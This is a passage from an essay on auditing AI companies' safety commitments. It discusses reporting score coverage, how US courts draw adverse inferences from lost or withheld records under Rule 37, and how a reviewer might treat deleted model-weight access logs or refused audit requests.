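Publishing coverage next to the score helps address the problem of companies hiding their failures. "100%, based on 12 of 20 commitments" is much less impressive than "100%". Readers may still overlook the coverage figure, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues gives some reason to worry that they will. The score range is harder to ignore if the reviewer prints it as the headline result. A scorecard could also rank companies by coverage in a separate table. A silent company would come last in that table, which would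 give it a reason to publish without accusing it of breaking a promise.

### What courts infer from missing records

Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that missing evidence would have hurt the side that failed to produce it. They do this less readily than many people assume. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that one side has lost. The judge considers these questions:

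- Did that side have a duty to keep the records because of a current or expected lawsuit?
- Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them?
- Is it impossible to restore or replace them?
- Did the loss harm the other side?

If the answer to all of these is yes, the judge may order only what is necessary to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable, or tell a jury to do so, only after finding that the side that lost them was not just careless but intended to keep the other side from using them in the case.

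A reviewer could treat missing access logs for a company's model weights in a similar way.

| What happened to the logs | Promise to limit access |
|---|---|
| The company routinely deletes logs after 90 days, and nobody had asked for these | Not assessed |
| The company had promised to keep them for a year and lost them by accident | Not assessed, but the promise to keep them is unmet |
| The company deleted them the day after the reviewer asked for them | Not assessed, with the dates of the request and the deletion |
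| The company deleted them, and internal messages show that it wanted to hide unauthorised access | Unmet |

In the last case, the messages are evidence of the breach, so the reviewer doesn't need to infer it from the missing logs. The third case is very suspicious, and some reviewers might want to mark it "unmet" too. But automatic deletion could have fallen on that day by coincidence, and a reviewer usually has no power to question the people responsible. Printing the two dates lets readers draw their own conclusions and gives the company a reason to explain itself.

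Courts can go further when a party still has the evidence but disobeys an order to produce it. Rule 37(b) allows the judge to treat the disputed facts as established against that party. By then, the party has usually had a chance to argue that the request was too broad or that the material was privileged, and a judge has ruled on those objections. A company that ignores a researcher's questionnaire has had no chance to put its objections to a judge.

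Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors make adverse inferences when a company denies access without good reason. This would be fairer with some of the same steps. The auditor could make a specific written request, set a deadline, and say in advance how a refusal will affect the report. The company could object, and an arbitrator could decide whether the objection was reasonable. If the company lost and still refused, the auditor would have good grounds to give a low estimate and tell the public about the refusal. The auditor doesn't have to treat the breach as proven, as a judge would, because an audit report can leave the question open, while a court must decide for one side.
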